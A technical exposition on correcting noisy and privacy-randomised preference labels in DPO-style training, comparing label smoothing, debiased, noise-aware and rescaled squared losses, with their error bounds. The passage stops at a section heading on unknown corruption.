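Random flips at a rate $\eta$ turn a true preference probability $p$ into $\tilde p = \eta+(1-2\eta)p$. A developer who knows $\eta$ and can measure $\tilde p$ recovers the truth with

$$p=\frac{\tilde p-\eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

Most pairs, however, have only one label, so $\tilde p$ can't be measured and the correction has to go into the loss. Four corrections are in use: label smoothing, the debiased log loss, the noise-aware log loss, and squared loss with rescaled labels. All but label smoothing recover $p$ given enough data.

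### Smoothing and debiasing

Label smoothing trains on both the recorded label and its opposite, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when the flip rate $\eta$ is 0.2. Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) instead subtract the opposite label's weighted loss and divide by $1-2\eta$. This gives the debiased log loss, and they call the method robust DPO. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) traces this correction to a 2013 paper on classification by Natarajan and colleagues, who called it the method of unbiased estimators.

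Write $A=\log(1+e^{-m})$ for the log loss on the recorded label. The loss on the opposite label is $\log(1+e^{m})=A+m$, so the two corrected losses are

$$\text{smoothing:}\quad (1-\eta)A+\eta(A+m)=A+\eta m,$$

$$\text{debiasing:}\quad \frac{(1-\eta)A-\eta(A+m)}{1-2\eta}=A-\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,m.$$

Each correction adds a linear function of the margin to the ordinary loss. In smoothing this term increases with the margin, which favours smaller margins, while in debiasing it decreases, which favours larger ones. Both losses stay convex because a linear term has no curvature.

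*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) explains why a line is enough. The log loss splits into two parts,

$$A=\log\!\left(2\cosh\frac m2\right)-\frac m2,$$

and swapping the winner and loser leaves the cosh part unchanged. Flips therefore affect only $-m/2$, and on average they multiply it by $1-2\eta$. Debiasing divides by this factor. Smoothing multiplies by it again, so as a correction for flips it goes the wrong way. In the earlier example, with a true probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, flips alone shrink the margin from 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.59, which is a probability of 0.644.

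Smoothing makes more sense for a model that can memorise single records. On a single record, the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$, or 1.39 at $\eta=0.2$, where the predicted probability is 0.8. If people would all agree on which response is better, and each response was equally likely to be the better one, then 0.8 is also the chance that the label is right. Like IPO's target, smoothing prevents a single label from driving a margin to infinity.

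By contrast, the debiased loss averaged over the flips equals the loss on the clean label at every margin, but its variance, $\eta(1-\eta)m^2/(1-2\eta)^2$, grows with the square of the margin. Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and the model correctly scores the winner 6 points above the loser, so the clean loss is 0.0025. The debiased loss is $-2.00$ if the label is correct and 8.00 if it is flipped. Its mean is still 0.0025, but its standard deviation is 4. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded if the network's outputs do.

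As the example shows, and as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes of such corrections generally, a debiased loss can be negative even when the original loss is positive. The debiased log loss has no lower bound. On a single record at $\eta=0.2$, its gradient never falls below 1/3 in magnitude, so raising the margin always lowers the loss. Gradient descent then takes the margin from 0 to 10 in about 26 units of training (steps times learning rate), compared with about 22,000 under the ordinary log loss. Debiasing therefore worsens the unchecked margin growth that IPO was meant to prevent.

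Chowdhury and colleagues describe robust DPO's updates as more aggressive than DPO's, in the right direction for correct labels and in the wrong direction for flipped ones. They argue that training progresses faster overall because fewer than half the labels are flipped. That holds when many records affect the same parameters, but the more aggressive updates don't help a model that fits each record separately.

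### Correcting the prediction instead

The noise-aware log loss leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of $\sigma(m)$, flips turn this into $(1-2\eta)\sigma(m)+\eta$, and the loss is

$$-\log\big((1-2\eta)\,\sigma(m)+\eta\big).$$

However strongly the model disagrees with a label, a flip could explain it, so the model never gives any label a probability below $\eta$. The loss therefore never exceeds $-\log\eta$, which is 1.61 at a flip rate of 0.2. The size of its gradient is

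$$\frac{(1-2\eta)\,\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))}{(1-2\eta)\,\sigma(m)+\eta}.$$

When the model confidently predicts the opposite of the recorded label, $\sigma(m)$ is close to zero and so is the gradient. At $m=-6$ and $\eta=0.2$, the gradient's magnitude is 0.007, compared with 0.998 for ordinary log loss and 0.005 for the Brier score. At this flip rate, the gradients of the corrected loss and the Brier score both peak when the model gives the recorded label a probability of one third, with magnitudes of 0.33 and 0.30 respectively. A log loss corrected in this way behaves much like a squared loss on the probability. It also has the Brier score's drawback of responding very weakly to correct labels when the model is confidently wrong.

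The resemblance is weaker at low flip rates. With $\eta=0.01$, a contradicted label at $m=-6$ still has a gradient of 0.19, because a model error is a much more likely explanation than a flipped label.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that both smoothing and the noise-aware loss are biased, meaning that their averages over the flips differ from the clean loss. An unbiased loss is sufficient for the right answer, but it isn't necessary. Bias moves the minimum for smoothing but not for the noise-aware loss. Because log loss is proper, the best fit under the noise-aware loss has $(1-2\eta)\sigma(m)+\eta=\tilde p$, and hence $\sigma(m)=p$.

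The noise-aware loss is no longer convex everywhere, only for margins above $-\frac12\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$, which is about $-0.69$ at a flip rate of 0.2. The smoothed loss is a convex upper bound on it, and Chowdhury and colleagues derive conservative DPO from this bound.

### Rescaling the labels in a squared loss

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) writes the debiased log loss as ordinary log loss with each label $y$ replaced by $(y-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$. At a flip rate of $\eta = 0.2$, the labels 0 and 1 become $-0.33$ and 1.33. Over the random flips, these values average to the clean label, though neither can be a probability. Smoothing instead replaces 0 and 1 with 0.2 and 0.8.

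Squared loss on the probability can use the same rescaled labels. For a recorded winner it becomes

$$\left(\sigma(m)-\frac{1-\eta}{1-2\eta}\right)^2.$$

This is the loss in Square χPO, apart from a constant factor that arises because Zhou and colleagues code the labels as $+1$ and $-1$ and multiply them by $1/(1-2\eta)$. Applying the debiasing formula directly to the Brier score gives the same expression plus a constant, so rescaling and debiasing are equivalent here. The loss is bounded above and below, lying between 0.11 and 1.78 at a flip rate of 0.2. The loss on a single record still keeps falling as the margin grows, because the predicted probability cannot reach the rescaled label of 1.33, but the gradient shrinks towards zero.

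The correction is even simpler for IPO because it only rescales the target. Debiasing $(m-t)^2$ gives $(m-\frac{t}{1-2\eta})^2$ plus a constant, so a target of 1 becomes 1.67 at a flip rate of $\eta = 0.2$. The loss stays convex, and the margin that minimizes it is finite even for a single record.

Chowdhury and colleagues extend their correction to both IPO and SLiC. For SLiC's hinge loss, the corrected loss still equals the clean loss on average, but it is no longer convex. At $\eta=0.2$, its slope goes from $-1.33$ to $-1.67$ and then to $-0.33$ as the margin $m$ increases, whereas a convex function's slope never decreases. *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) reports the same problem for the losses it debiases. The logistic and squared-margin losses remain convex after correction because swapping winner and loser changes each of them by a constant multiple of $m$.

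The table compares the losses at a flip rate of 0.2. A negative gradient raises the margin.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient at $m=-6$ | Gradient at $m=-1$ | Gradient at $m=6$ | Fitted probability when $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no correction | $A$ | $-0.998$ | $-0.731$ | $-0.002$ | 0.74 |
| Smoothing | $A+\eta m$ | $-0.798$ | $-0.531$ | $+0.198$ | 0.644 |
| Debiased log loss | $A-\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}m$ | $-1.331$ | $-1.064$ | $-0.336$ | 0.90 |
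| Noise-aware log loss | $-\log((1-2\eta)\sigma(m)+\eta)$ | $-0.007$ | $-0.326$ | $-0.002$ | 0.90 |
| Rescaled squared loss | $(\sigma(m)-\frac{1-\eta}{1-2\eta})^2$ | $-0.007$ | $-0.419$ | $-0.002$ | 0.90 |

With unlimited data, the last three losses give the same result. On a single confident record, the noise-aware log loss is nearly identical to the squared loss, while the debiased log loss differs clearly from both.

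### What robust DPO guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main result for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, up to normalisation. In the directions that the data cover, the error in the learned parameters is of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\eta)}\sqrt{\frac dn}+B\sqrt\lambda.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $B$ is the bound on the size of the parameters, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the analysis stable in directions the data hardly cover. The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the margins the policy can reach. It shrinks roughly exponentially as the largest margin grows, so allowing margins up to 4 makes the first term about 14 times larger than if all margins were near zero. The suboptimality gap is at most this error times a factor that depends on the largest reward and on how well the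 reference model's responses cover the features.

When the data cover every direction, the $\lambda$ term drops out. Robust DPO then needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many noisy records as DPO needs clean ones. This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

Without full coverage, the theorem requires $\lambda$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms. The $\sqrt{\lambda}$ part of the bound then shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. In the Square χPO paper, Zhou and colleagues criticise robust DPO for this slow rate and for needing data that cover every policy in the class. They add that for general policies, such as neural networks, robust DPO's guaranteed gap doesn't shrink to zero.

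The criticized rate was a limitation of the proof, not of the method. In their unified analysis, Zhou and colleagues show that $\lambda$ can be as small as order $d/n$, again ignoring logarithms, which gives the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for the same loss and the same log-linear policies. The coverage requirement remains, and they note that standard DPO can't avoid it.

For neural policies, the robust DPO bound contains a term that depends on the curvature of the network's outputs and not on $n$. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this term doesn't vanish, but the policy may still improve with more data, because the bound is only an upper bound. For a finite set of policies with bounded margins, one of which matches the true preferences, the average debiased loss approaches the clean loss for all the policies at once as the data grow. The preference probabilities of the best-fitting policy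 therefore approach the true ones. This suggests that the leftover term probably comes from treating the network as nearly linear.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, could bound the error of the noise-aware log loss only for flip rates below $1/(1+e^{2LB})$, where $L$ limits the size of the features. With $L=B=1$ the limit is 12%, and raising $B$ to 3 lowers it to 0.25%. Above the limit, their proof fails because the loss is no longer strongly convex, so they switched to the debiased loss, which is strongly convex at every flip rate below one half.

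Weng and colleagues have since shown that the switch was unnecessary, by proving that the noise-aware loss achieves a near-optimal rate at any flip rate below one half, for general model classes as well as linear ones. The explanation does not require convexity. Minimizing this loss is ordinary maximum likelihood on the noisy labels, so the model learns the noisy probabilities at the usual rate. An error in a noisy probability is $1-2\eta$ times the error in the clean one, so converting back to clean probabilities multiplies the squared error by $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, the same factor as for robust DPO. A lower bound in the 2023 paper shows that no estimator can avoid an increase of this order as the flip rate approaches one half.

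### When the assumed rate is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the developer uses the correct $\eta$. The pair with a true probability of 0.9 has a true flip rate of 0.2, so 74% of its recorded labels favour the better response. The table shows the effect of changing the assumed rate for this pair.

| Assumed rate | Implied probability $(0.74-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$ | Margin under the debiased, noise-aware and rescaled squared losses | Margin under corrected IPO, $t=1$ | Margin under smoothing |
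|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 (true) | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | Infinite | 1.20 | 0.39 |

Assuming a rate of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.8, which is still better than no correction. Assuming a rate of 0.3 gives a probability of 1.1, which no margin can produce, so the fitted margin diverges under every correction that aims to recover $p$ through the sigmoid. It diverges faster under the debiased log loss, where the average gradient never falls below 0.1, than under the other two, where the average gradient shrinks towards zero. Corrected IPO gives a margin that is too large but finite.

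With these two rates, the divergence affects every pair on which more than 83% of people truly agree. Guessing too low leaves some shrinkage, but guessing too high can make the fit diverge, so a developer who is unsure should guess low. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) suggests doing this by mixing the assumed noise with a no-noise assumption before inverting it. An equal mix lowers a guess of 0.3 to 0.15 and the implied probability from 1.1 to 0.84.

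Even with the correct rate, a model can still diverge when each pair has few labels. If three people judge the pair above, there is a 41% chance that all three recorded labels favour the better response. The observed frequency is then 1, and the corrected probability is 1.33. A model that can fit each pair separately will diverge on such pairs, so these corrections need another safeguard, such as parameters shared across many pairs, early stopping or a cap on the margin.

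### Estimating the rate

Robust DPO's theory assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. If the held-out labels are noisy too, accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing the rate. Flipping labels uniformly at rate $\eta$ turns a clean accuracy $a$ into $\eta+(1-2\eta)a$, which keeps models in the right order. But changing the assumed rate mostly rescales the margins and leaves the predicted winners the same, so accuracy changes little.

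Held-out log loss is sensitive to the size of the margins, but it can't identify the flip rate either if the model is flexible enough. If 74% of labels on a pair favour one response, every assumed rate from 0 to 0.26 fits them perfectly with a suitable margin. The rate can be identified only if the model is limited in what it can represent. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, requires the margin of A over C to equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Suppose the last two are both 2.20, so the margin of A over C is 4.39 after rounding, and 20% of labels are flipped. Without a correction, the fitted margins are 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C and 1.34 for A over C, which don't add up. With an assumed rate of 0.1 they are 1.39, 1.39 and 1.86, which still don't add up. They add up only at the true rate. The weakness of this method is that any other departure from the Bradley-Terry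 model can also be mistaken for flipped labels.

The data also give an upper limit on the flip rate. Under uniform flips, no noisy probability can exceed $1-\eta$, so if people agree 90% of the time on some large group of similar pairs, the flip rate is at most 10%. A developer can also estimate the rate by planting pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct reply against gibberish, and counting the errors. At a true rate of 0.2, 400 such pairs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.02. Annotators probably make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs than on ordinary ones, so the estimate is likely to be low, though underestimating the rate is safer than overestimating it.

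Asking the same people the same questions again avoids that problem. If their preferences are stable and each answer has an independent chance $\eta$ of being recorded wrongly, their two recorded answers will differ at a rate of $2\eta(1-\eta)$, so a 32% rate of disagreement would imply a flip rate of 0.2. People also change their answers when the options are close, even without any recording error, and this pushes the estimate up.

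### Rates that vary

A single average rate works well when some annotators are more careful than others but pairs are assigned to them at random. If half of them flip 10% of labels and the other half flip 30%, the pair with $p=0.9$ has noisy probabilities of 0.82 and 0.66. These average to 0.74, the same as if everyone flipped 20%.

A developer who knows each annotator's error rate can do better, but the result depends on the loss. At a margin of zero, the noise-aware loss gives a label from a careful annotator a gradient of 0.4 and one from a careless annotator 0.2. The debiased log loss gives them 0.625 and 1.25, so the less reliable label has twice the gradient. The debiased gradient is still correct on average, because the larger swings cancel out, but the estimate is noisier than it needs to be. Multiplying each annotator's debiased loss by $(1-2\eta)^2$ restores the two-to-one ratio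 in favour of the careful annotator.

If the rate of wrong labels varies between pairs, correcting with a single rate causes bias as well as noise. Suppose $p=0.9$ for two pairs, and the labels flip 10% of the time on the first and 30% on the second, but the developer assumes 20% for both. The corrected probabilities are 1.03 and 0.77, so the margin diverges on the first pair and remains too small on the second.

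If the error rate depends on which response is truly preferred, the correction needs two rates. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* gives the formula. Let $\rho_1$ be the chance that a true preference for the first response is recorded wrongly, $\rho_0$ the same for the second, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ the losses for labels favouring the first and second. The corrected losses are

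$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\rho_0)\ell_1-\rho_1\ell_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-\rho_1)\ell_0-\rho_0\ell_1}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

Suppose annotators always record a preference for the first response correctly but record a preference for the second wrongly half the time. The corrected loss is then $\ell_1$ for a label favoring the first response and $2\ell_0-\ell_1$ for a label favoring the second. Doubling $\ell_0$ compensates for the half of the preferences for the second response that were recorded wrongly, and subtracting $\ell_1$ cancels, on average, the loss those wrong labels add.

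The same formula works if the rates differ between examples. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes this version, which is unbiased if the developer knows the rates for every example. With one label per pair, the developer can't estimate a separate rate for each pair from the labels alone, and has to assume that the rate depends on something observable, such as the annotator, the length of the responses or the model that wrote them.

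## Privacy by randomising each label

When people randomise their own labels to keep them private, the developer knows the flip rate exactly because the procedure sets it. S. L. Warner proposed this procedure, called randomised response, in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In one simple version, each respondent tosses a coin out of the interviewer's sight, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. If 60% of people say "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20%. The interviewer can't tell whether any particular "yes" is truthful, but knows that every "no" is.

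Preference labels need protection in both directions, so the version for them is symmetric. Before the label leaves the person's device, a random draw flips it with probability

$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and leaves it alone otherwise. The chance of reporting "1" is then $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ for someone whose true label is 1, and $1/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ for someone whose true label is 0. The first is $e^\varepsilon$ times the second, which is exactly the largest ratio that $\varepsilon$-local privacy allows. The same holds for a report of "0" with the roles reversed.

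By Bayes' rule, a report can therefore multiply an observer's odds by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Suppose the observer is already 90% sure which response a person preferred, just from reading the two responses. At $\varepsilon=1$, a report that agrees with this guess raises the observer's confidence to 96%. The guarantee limits only how much the report adds to what the observer could already guess.

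A lower flip rate would push the ratio above $e^\varepsilon$, so no symmetric flip can be more accurate and equally private. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) cites a stronger result from 2014: among all $\varepsilon$-locally private mechanisms for a yes-or-no answer, this one best separates the two true answers and gives the estimate with the smallest variance. Weng and colleagues add that any other private randomiser for a binary label is equivalent to randomised response followed by another random step that doesn't depend on the true label.

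### What training can and cannot undo

Training cannot weaken this protection. Let $f$ be all later processing of a randomised label, including the choice of loss. The result $f(\mathcal{R}(y))$ lands in a set $S$ exactly when $\mathcal{R}(y)$ lands in the set of labels that $f$ sends to $S$. The privacy inequality holds for that set of labels, so it also holds for $f(\mathcal{R}(y))$ and $S$. Because of this property, called post-processing, log loss, squared loss and all their corrected forms give the same privacy guarantee and can differ only in accuracy.

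The privacy guarantee holds only if nobody uses the raw labels later. A developer who trains on randomised labels but chooses the learning rate using a validation set of raw labels loses the guarantee for the people in that set.

The guarantee also applies to each label separately. If a person judges ten pairs that all bear on the same political opinion, each with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the ten reports together have only the protection of $\varepsilon=5$. In the worst case, an observer who was 50% sure of the person's opinion could become 99.3% sure.

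Randomising the labels leaves the prompts and responses unprotected. Chowdhury and colleagues treat prompts as public because they usually come from an existing dataset. This is reasonable for hired annotators working through a fixed list, but much less so for people rating answers to questions they typed themselves. If someone asks about a medical condition and then rates the answers, randomisation protects the rating, but the question still reveals the condition.

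### The price in labels

In terms of $\varepsilon$, the factor $1/(1-2\eta)$ that corrects for flips becomes the privacy factor

$$c(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{1-2\eta}=\frac{e^\varepsilon+1}{e^\varepsilon-1}.$$

As with any random flips, a learner needs about $c(\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to get back to the original accuracy.

| $\varepsilon$ | Flip rate | $c(\varepsilon)$ | Labels needed, $c(\varepsilon)^2$ | Highest certainty for an observer starting at 50% | Reports favouring the better response when $p=0.9$ |
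|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 4.08 | 16.7 times | 62% | 60% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.16 | 4.7 times | 73% | 68% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.7 times | 88% | 80% |

For small $\varepsilon$ the multiplier is close to $4/\varepsilon^2$, so it is about 400 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Chowdhury and colleagues included that setting in their simulations, which used 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic comparisons. Their largest dataset was then equivalent to about 25 clean comparisons. As expected, the estimator had a larger error when trained on randomised labels than on clean ones.

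The multipliers in the table apply to pairs on which people are about evenly split. The multiplier is larger when people mostly agree, because clean labels on such a pair hardly vary and randomised ones vary a lot. At $\varepsilon=1$, estimating a preference probability of 0.9 as accurately as before takes 11 times as many labels, and estimating one of 0.99 takes 94 times as many. A developer who collects 4.7 times the data will therefore estimate the clearest preferences less accurately than expected.

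The privacy factor also grows with the number of options. If people choose the best of $K$ responses, the device reports the true choice with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+K-1)$ and otherwise reports one of the others at random. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the factor becomes $(e^\varepsilon+K-1)/(e^\varepsilon-1)$. With four responses and $\varepsilon=1$, the device reports the true choice 48% of the time and the factor is 3.3, compared with 2.2 for a pair, although a four-way choice also carries more information before randomisation.

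Randomised response has a further problem with rating scales. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), which trains a language model to predict survey ratings, points out that the method ignores the order of the labels, so a 5 is as likely to become a 1 as to become a 4. The paper's pipeline also aggregates the raw responses before randomising the result, so respondents have to trust the aggregator, whereas the local model doesn't require this trust.

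### The dispute over log loss

Chowdhury and colleagues' first bound, for the noise-aware log loss, holds only for $\varepsilon>2LB$, which is the limit on the flip rate described earlier. For rewards linear in $d$ features, it puts the parameter error, in the directions that the data cover, at order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon+2LB}+1}{e^{\varepsilon-2LB}-1}\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid. The bound does shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so what is suboptimal is the privacy factor. With $L=B=1$ and $\varepsilon=3$ it is 87, while $c(3)$ is 1.1.

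The analysis appears to have been loose. As $\varepsilon$ grows, flips become rare and the noise-aware loss approaches ordinary log loss, so the privacy factor should fall to 1. In this bound it falls only to $e^{4LB}$, or about 55.

Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that the likelihood was ill-suited to a tight estimate because randomising shrinks the log-odds of a label, for example from 2.20 to 0.78 when $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$. With the debiased log loss, whose scores keep the clean log-odds, they obtained the factor $c(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon>0$. They also proved a $c(\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$ bound for training that reads each record only once, provided the data cover every direction.

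The argument about log-odds is weak, however, because the randomised labels do have smaller log-odds, and a loss that predicts this models them correctly. The simulations don't settle the question either, since they omitted the noise-aware loss.

The 2023 results covered linear rewards only. With Square χPO, which uses squared loss on the probability and labels rescaled by $c(\varepsilon)$, Zhou and colleagues extended the rate in 2025 to general classes of policies, including neural networks. Their bound on the suboptimality gap is

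$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\kappa\,c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa=e^{2R}\,\frac{V}{R}\sqrt{C}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, $R$ is the largest possible reward and $V$ limits the difference between two implicit rewards. $C$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. For log-linear policies with $d$ features, $\log|\Pi|$ becomes roughly $d$.

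When labels are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, each rescaled label has magnitude $c(\varepsilon)$ and its expected value is the original label. Standard least-squares theory then gives a squared error of order $c(\varepsilon)^2\log|\Pi|/n$.

Other factors often affect this bound more than privacy does. If $V/R$ stays the same, raising the largest reward from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound by 7.4, while adding privacy at $\varepsilon=0.5$ multiplies it by 4.08.

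For randomised response alone, the boundedness of squared loss is no advantage over the noise-aware log loss, which is also bounded. In December 2025, Weng and colleagues proved that the plain likelihood can reach the optimal rate. Both earlier successful methods had replaced it, and Weng and colleagues describe a prevailing belief in the field that it could not reach that rate.

### How the 2025 proof works

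Let $\Theta$ be a finite set of candidate models, one of which is correct. For a given pair, let $p$ be the clean probability under a candidate and $q$ the clean probability under the correct model, and let $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$ be the corresponding probabilities for the randomised label. The noise-aware loss is ordinary log loss on the randomised labels, so the standard theory of maximum likelihood applies.

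That theory controls the Hellinger distance, which for a binary label is defined by

$$D^2=(\sqrt{\tilde p}-\sqrt{\tilde q})^2+(\sqrt{1-\tilde p}-\sqrt{1-\tilde q})^2.$$

Weng and colleagues take the bound on this distance from earlier work, but for independent records the core of it is short. Let $\Lambda$ be the likelihood of all $n$ labels under a wrong candidate divided by their likelihood under the correct model. Each label contributes one factor to $\Lambda$, and the expected square root of that factor is $1-D^2/2$. The expected value of $\sqrt\Lambda$ is therefore at most $e^{-n\bar D^2/2}$, where $\bar D^2$ is the average of $D^2$ over the records. The wrong candidate can have the lower loss only if $\Lambda$ is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is also at most $e^{-n\bar D^2/2}$. Adding up these probabilities over all candidates shows that, with probability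 at least $1-\delta$, the model with the lowest loss satisfies

$$\bar D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Theta|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The next step passes from Hellinger distance to total variation distance, which for a binary label is just $|\tilde p-\tilde q|$ and never exceeds $D$. Finally, converting noisy probabilities back to clean ones divides the squared difference by $(1-2\eta)^2$, which is the same as multiplying it by $c(\varepsilon)^2$:

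$$\text{average of }(p-q)^2\;\le\;c(\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{2\log(|\Theta|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, 100,000 labels and $\delta=0.05$, this guarantees a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 1.8 percentage points for clean labels, 4.0 points at $\varepsilon=1$ and 7.5 points at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

The proof does not require convexity, so the earlier failure came from the analysis. But the proof assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss, which is harder to guarantee when the loss is non-convex.

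Converting errors in probability into errors in reward multiplies them by a further factor, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large margins. If margins stay between $-2$ and 2, an error of 4.0 percentage points in the probability can become an error of up to 0.38 in the margin. The $e^{2R}$ in $\kappa$ comes from this step.

Weng and colleagues apply the result in Priv-χPO, which is χPO with the noise-aware log loss in place of ordinary log loss. It has the same bound as Square χPO, including $\kappa$. Both methods need a suitable $\beta$, which the proof sets in proportion to $c(\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\beta$ should therefore be about four times as large as for clean labels. The exact value also depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, which the developer usually doesn't know.

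### What the lower bounds establish

No other loss can improve on this dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $n$ in general. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that every estimator with $\varepsilon$-local label privacy has, in the worst case, an expected squared parameter error of at least order

$$\frac dn+\frac{d}{(e^\varepsilon-1)^2\,n}.$$

The first term is the error without privacy, and the second is the error that privacy adds. This matches the upper bound, since $c(\varepsilon)=1+2/(e^\varepsilon-1)$. The result applies to every local randomiser and every loss, because the proof depends only on how much information a private label can carry.

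For example, about 100 clean labels are enough to tell whether 50% or 60% of people prefer a response, if we require the two possibilities to be two standard errors apart. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, randomising shrinks the 10-point gap to 2.4 points in the reported labels, so the same test takes about 1,670 labels. A better loss can't recover the information that randomising removes.

Weng and colleagues take their lower bounds for policies from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. A learner who sees only comparisons cannot in general do better than one who sees the rewards, so the bandit lower bounds also apply to learning from comparisons.

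Chowdhury and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $1/\gamma$, which is 9.5 when $LB=1$ and about 3,000 when $LB=4$. They list a milder dependence on $\gamma$ as an open problem. The debiased, noise-aware and squared losses all have the optimal privacy factor, but the gap between the bounds is too large to use them to rank the three losses on a real dataset.

### Faster rates with a KL penalty

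The rate improves to $1/n$ if the measure of success includes the penalty for leaving the reference model, that is, if it is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best policy for this objective is the exponential formula from which DPO starts. If a learner puts a slightly wrong reward into that formula, the objective falls by roughly the variance of the error divided by $2\beta$. The drop is quadratic in the error because the objective is flat at its maximum. A reward error of order $c(\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$ therefore lowers the objective by only about $c(\varepsilon)^2/(\beta n)$, so halving the gap takes twice as much data rather than four times as much.

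*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves this rate for randomised labels, with a matching lower bound. The method fits a reward model with the noise-aware log loss, then lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. The reduction grows with $c(\varepsilon)$ because noisier labels justify more caution. As with the slower rate, $n$ randomised labels are as informative as $n/c(\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. The abstract gives the privacy factor as $1/(e^\varepsilon-1)^2$, which would approach 0 as privacy weakens, but the theorem has $c(\varepsilon)^2$, which correctly approaches 1.

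Weng and colleagues describe their paper as the first to show that a likelihood-based log loss can be near-optimal under privacy. Their claim to be first holds for reward without the penalty, but Wu and colleagues had already shown this for the penalised objective in October 2025, two months earlier.

Leaving other factors aside, the faster rate, $c(\varepsilon)^2/(\beta n)$, is smaller than $c(\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$ only when $\beta$ is larger than $c(\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 labels, this threshold is 0.01 without privacy and 0.04 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. The faster rate does not favour log loss either, because Weng and colleagues derive it for squared loss too.

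### Labels that arrive in rounds

All the methods so far learn from a fixed dataset, so they depend on how well it covers good responses, whereas an online learner can collect the comparisons it needs. In Weng and colleagues' PrivXPO, a user sends a question in each round and gets two responses, one from the current policy and one from the reference model. The user picks one, the device randomises the label, and the learner refits the policy to all the labels so far with the noise-aware log loss. An extra term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, which pushes the policy to try new ones. A weight of $c(\varepsilon)^2$ on the log loss compensates for the weaker signal in randomised labels.

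After $T$ rounds, the gap in the penalised objective is of order $c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)/T}$, times a factor that depends on the reward range and coverability. Coverability measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover all the policies in the class, so the bound no longer depends on the developer's dataset. The convergence result for log loss still applies because it allows each question and pair of responses to depend on earlier rounds. SquareXPO, the version with squared loss, has the same bound when privacy is the only source of noise.

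Wu and colleagues also have a faster online method, for which they switch from log loss to least squares. The sum of the gaps over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T/(e^\varepsilon-1)^2$, so the average gap falls almost as fast as $1/T$.

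## Labels corrupted in unknown ways

A developer can correct for random flips because they move each preference probability to a known place. Huber corruption at rate $\alpha$ moves it to

$$\tilde p=(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha\,b,$$

where $b$ is the probability that a bad label favours the first response. Nobody knows $b$, and it can differ from pair to pair. Random flips are the special case $b=1-p$ with $\alpha=\eta$, and the correction works only because this $b$ is known.

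### Why no correction exists

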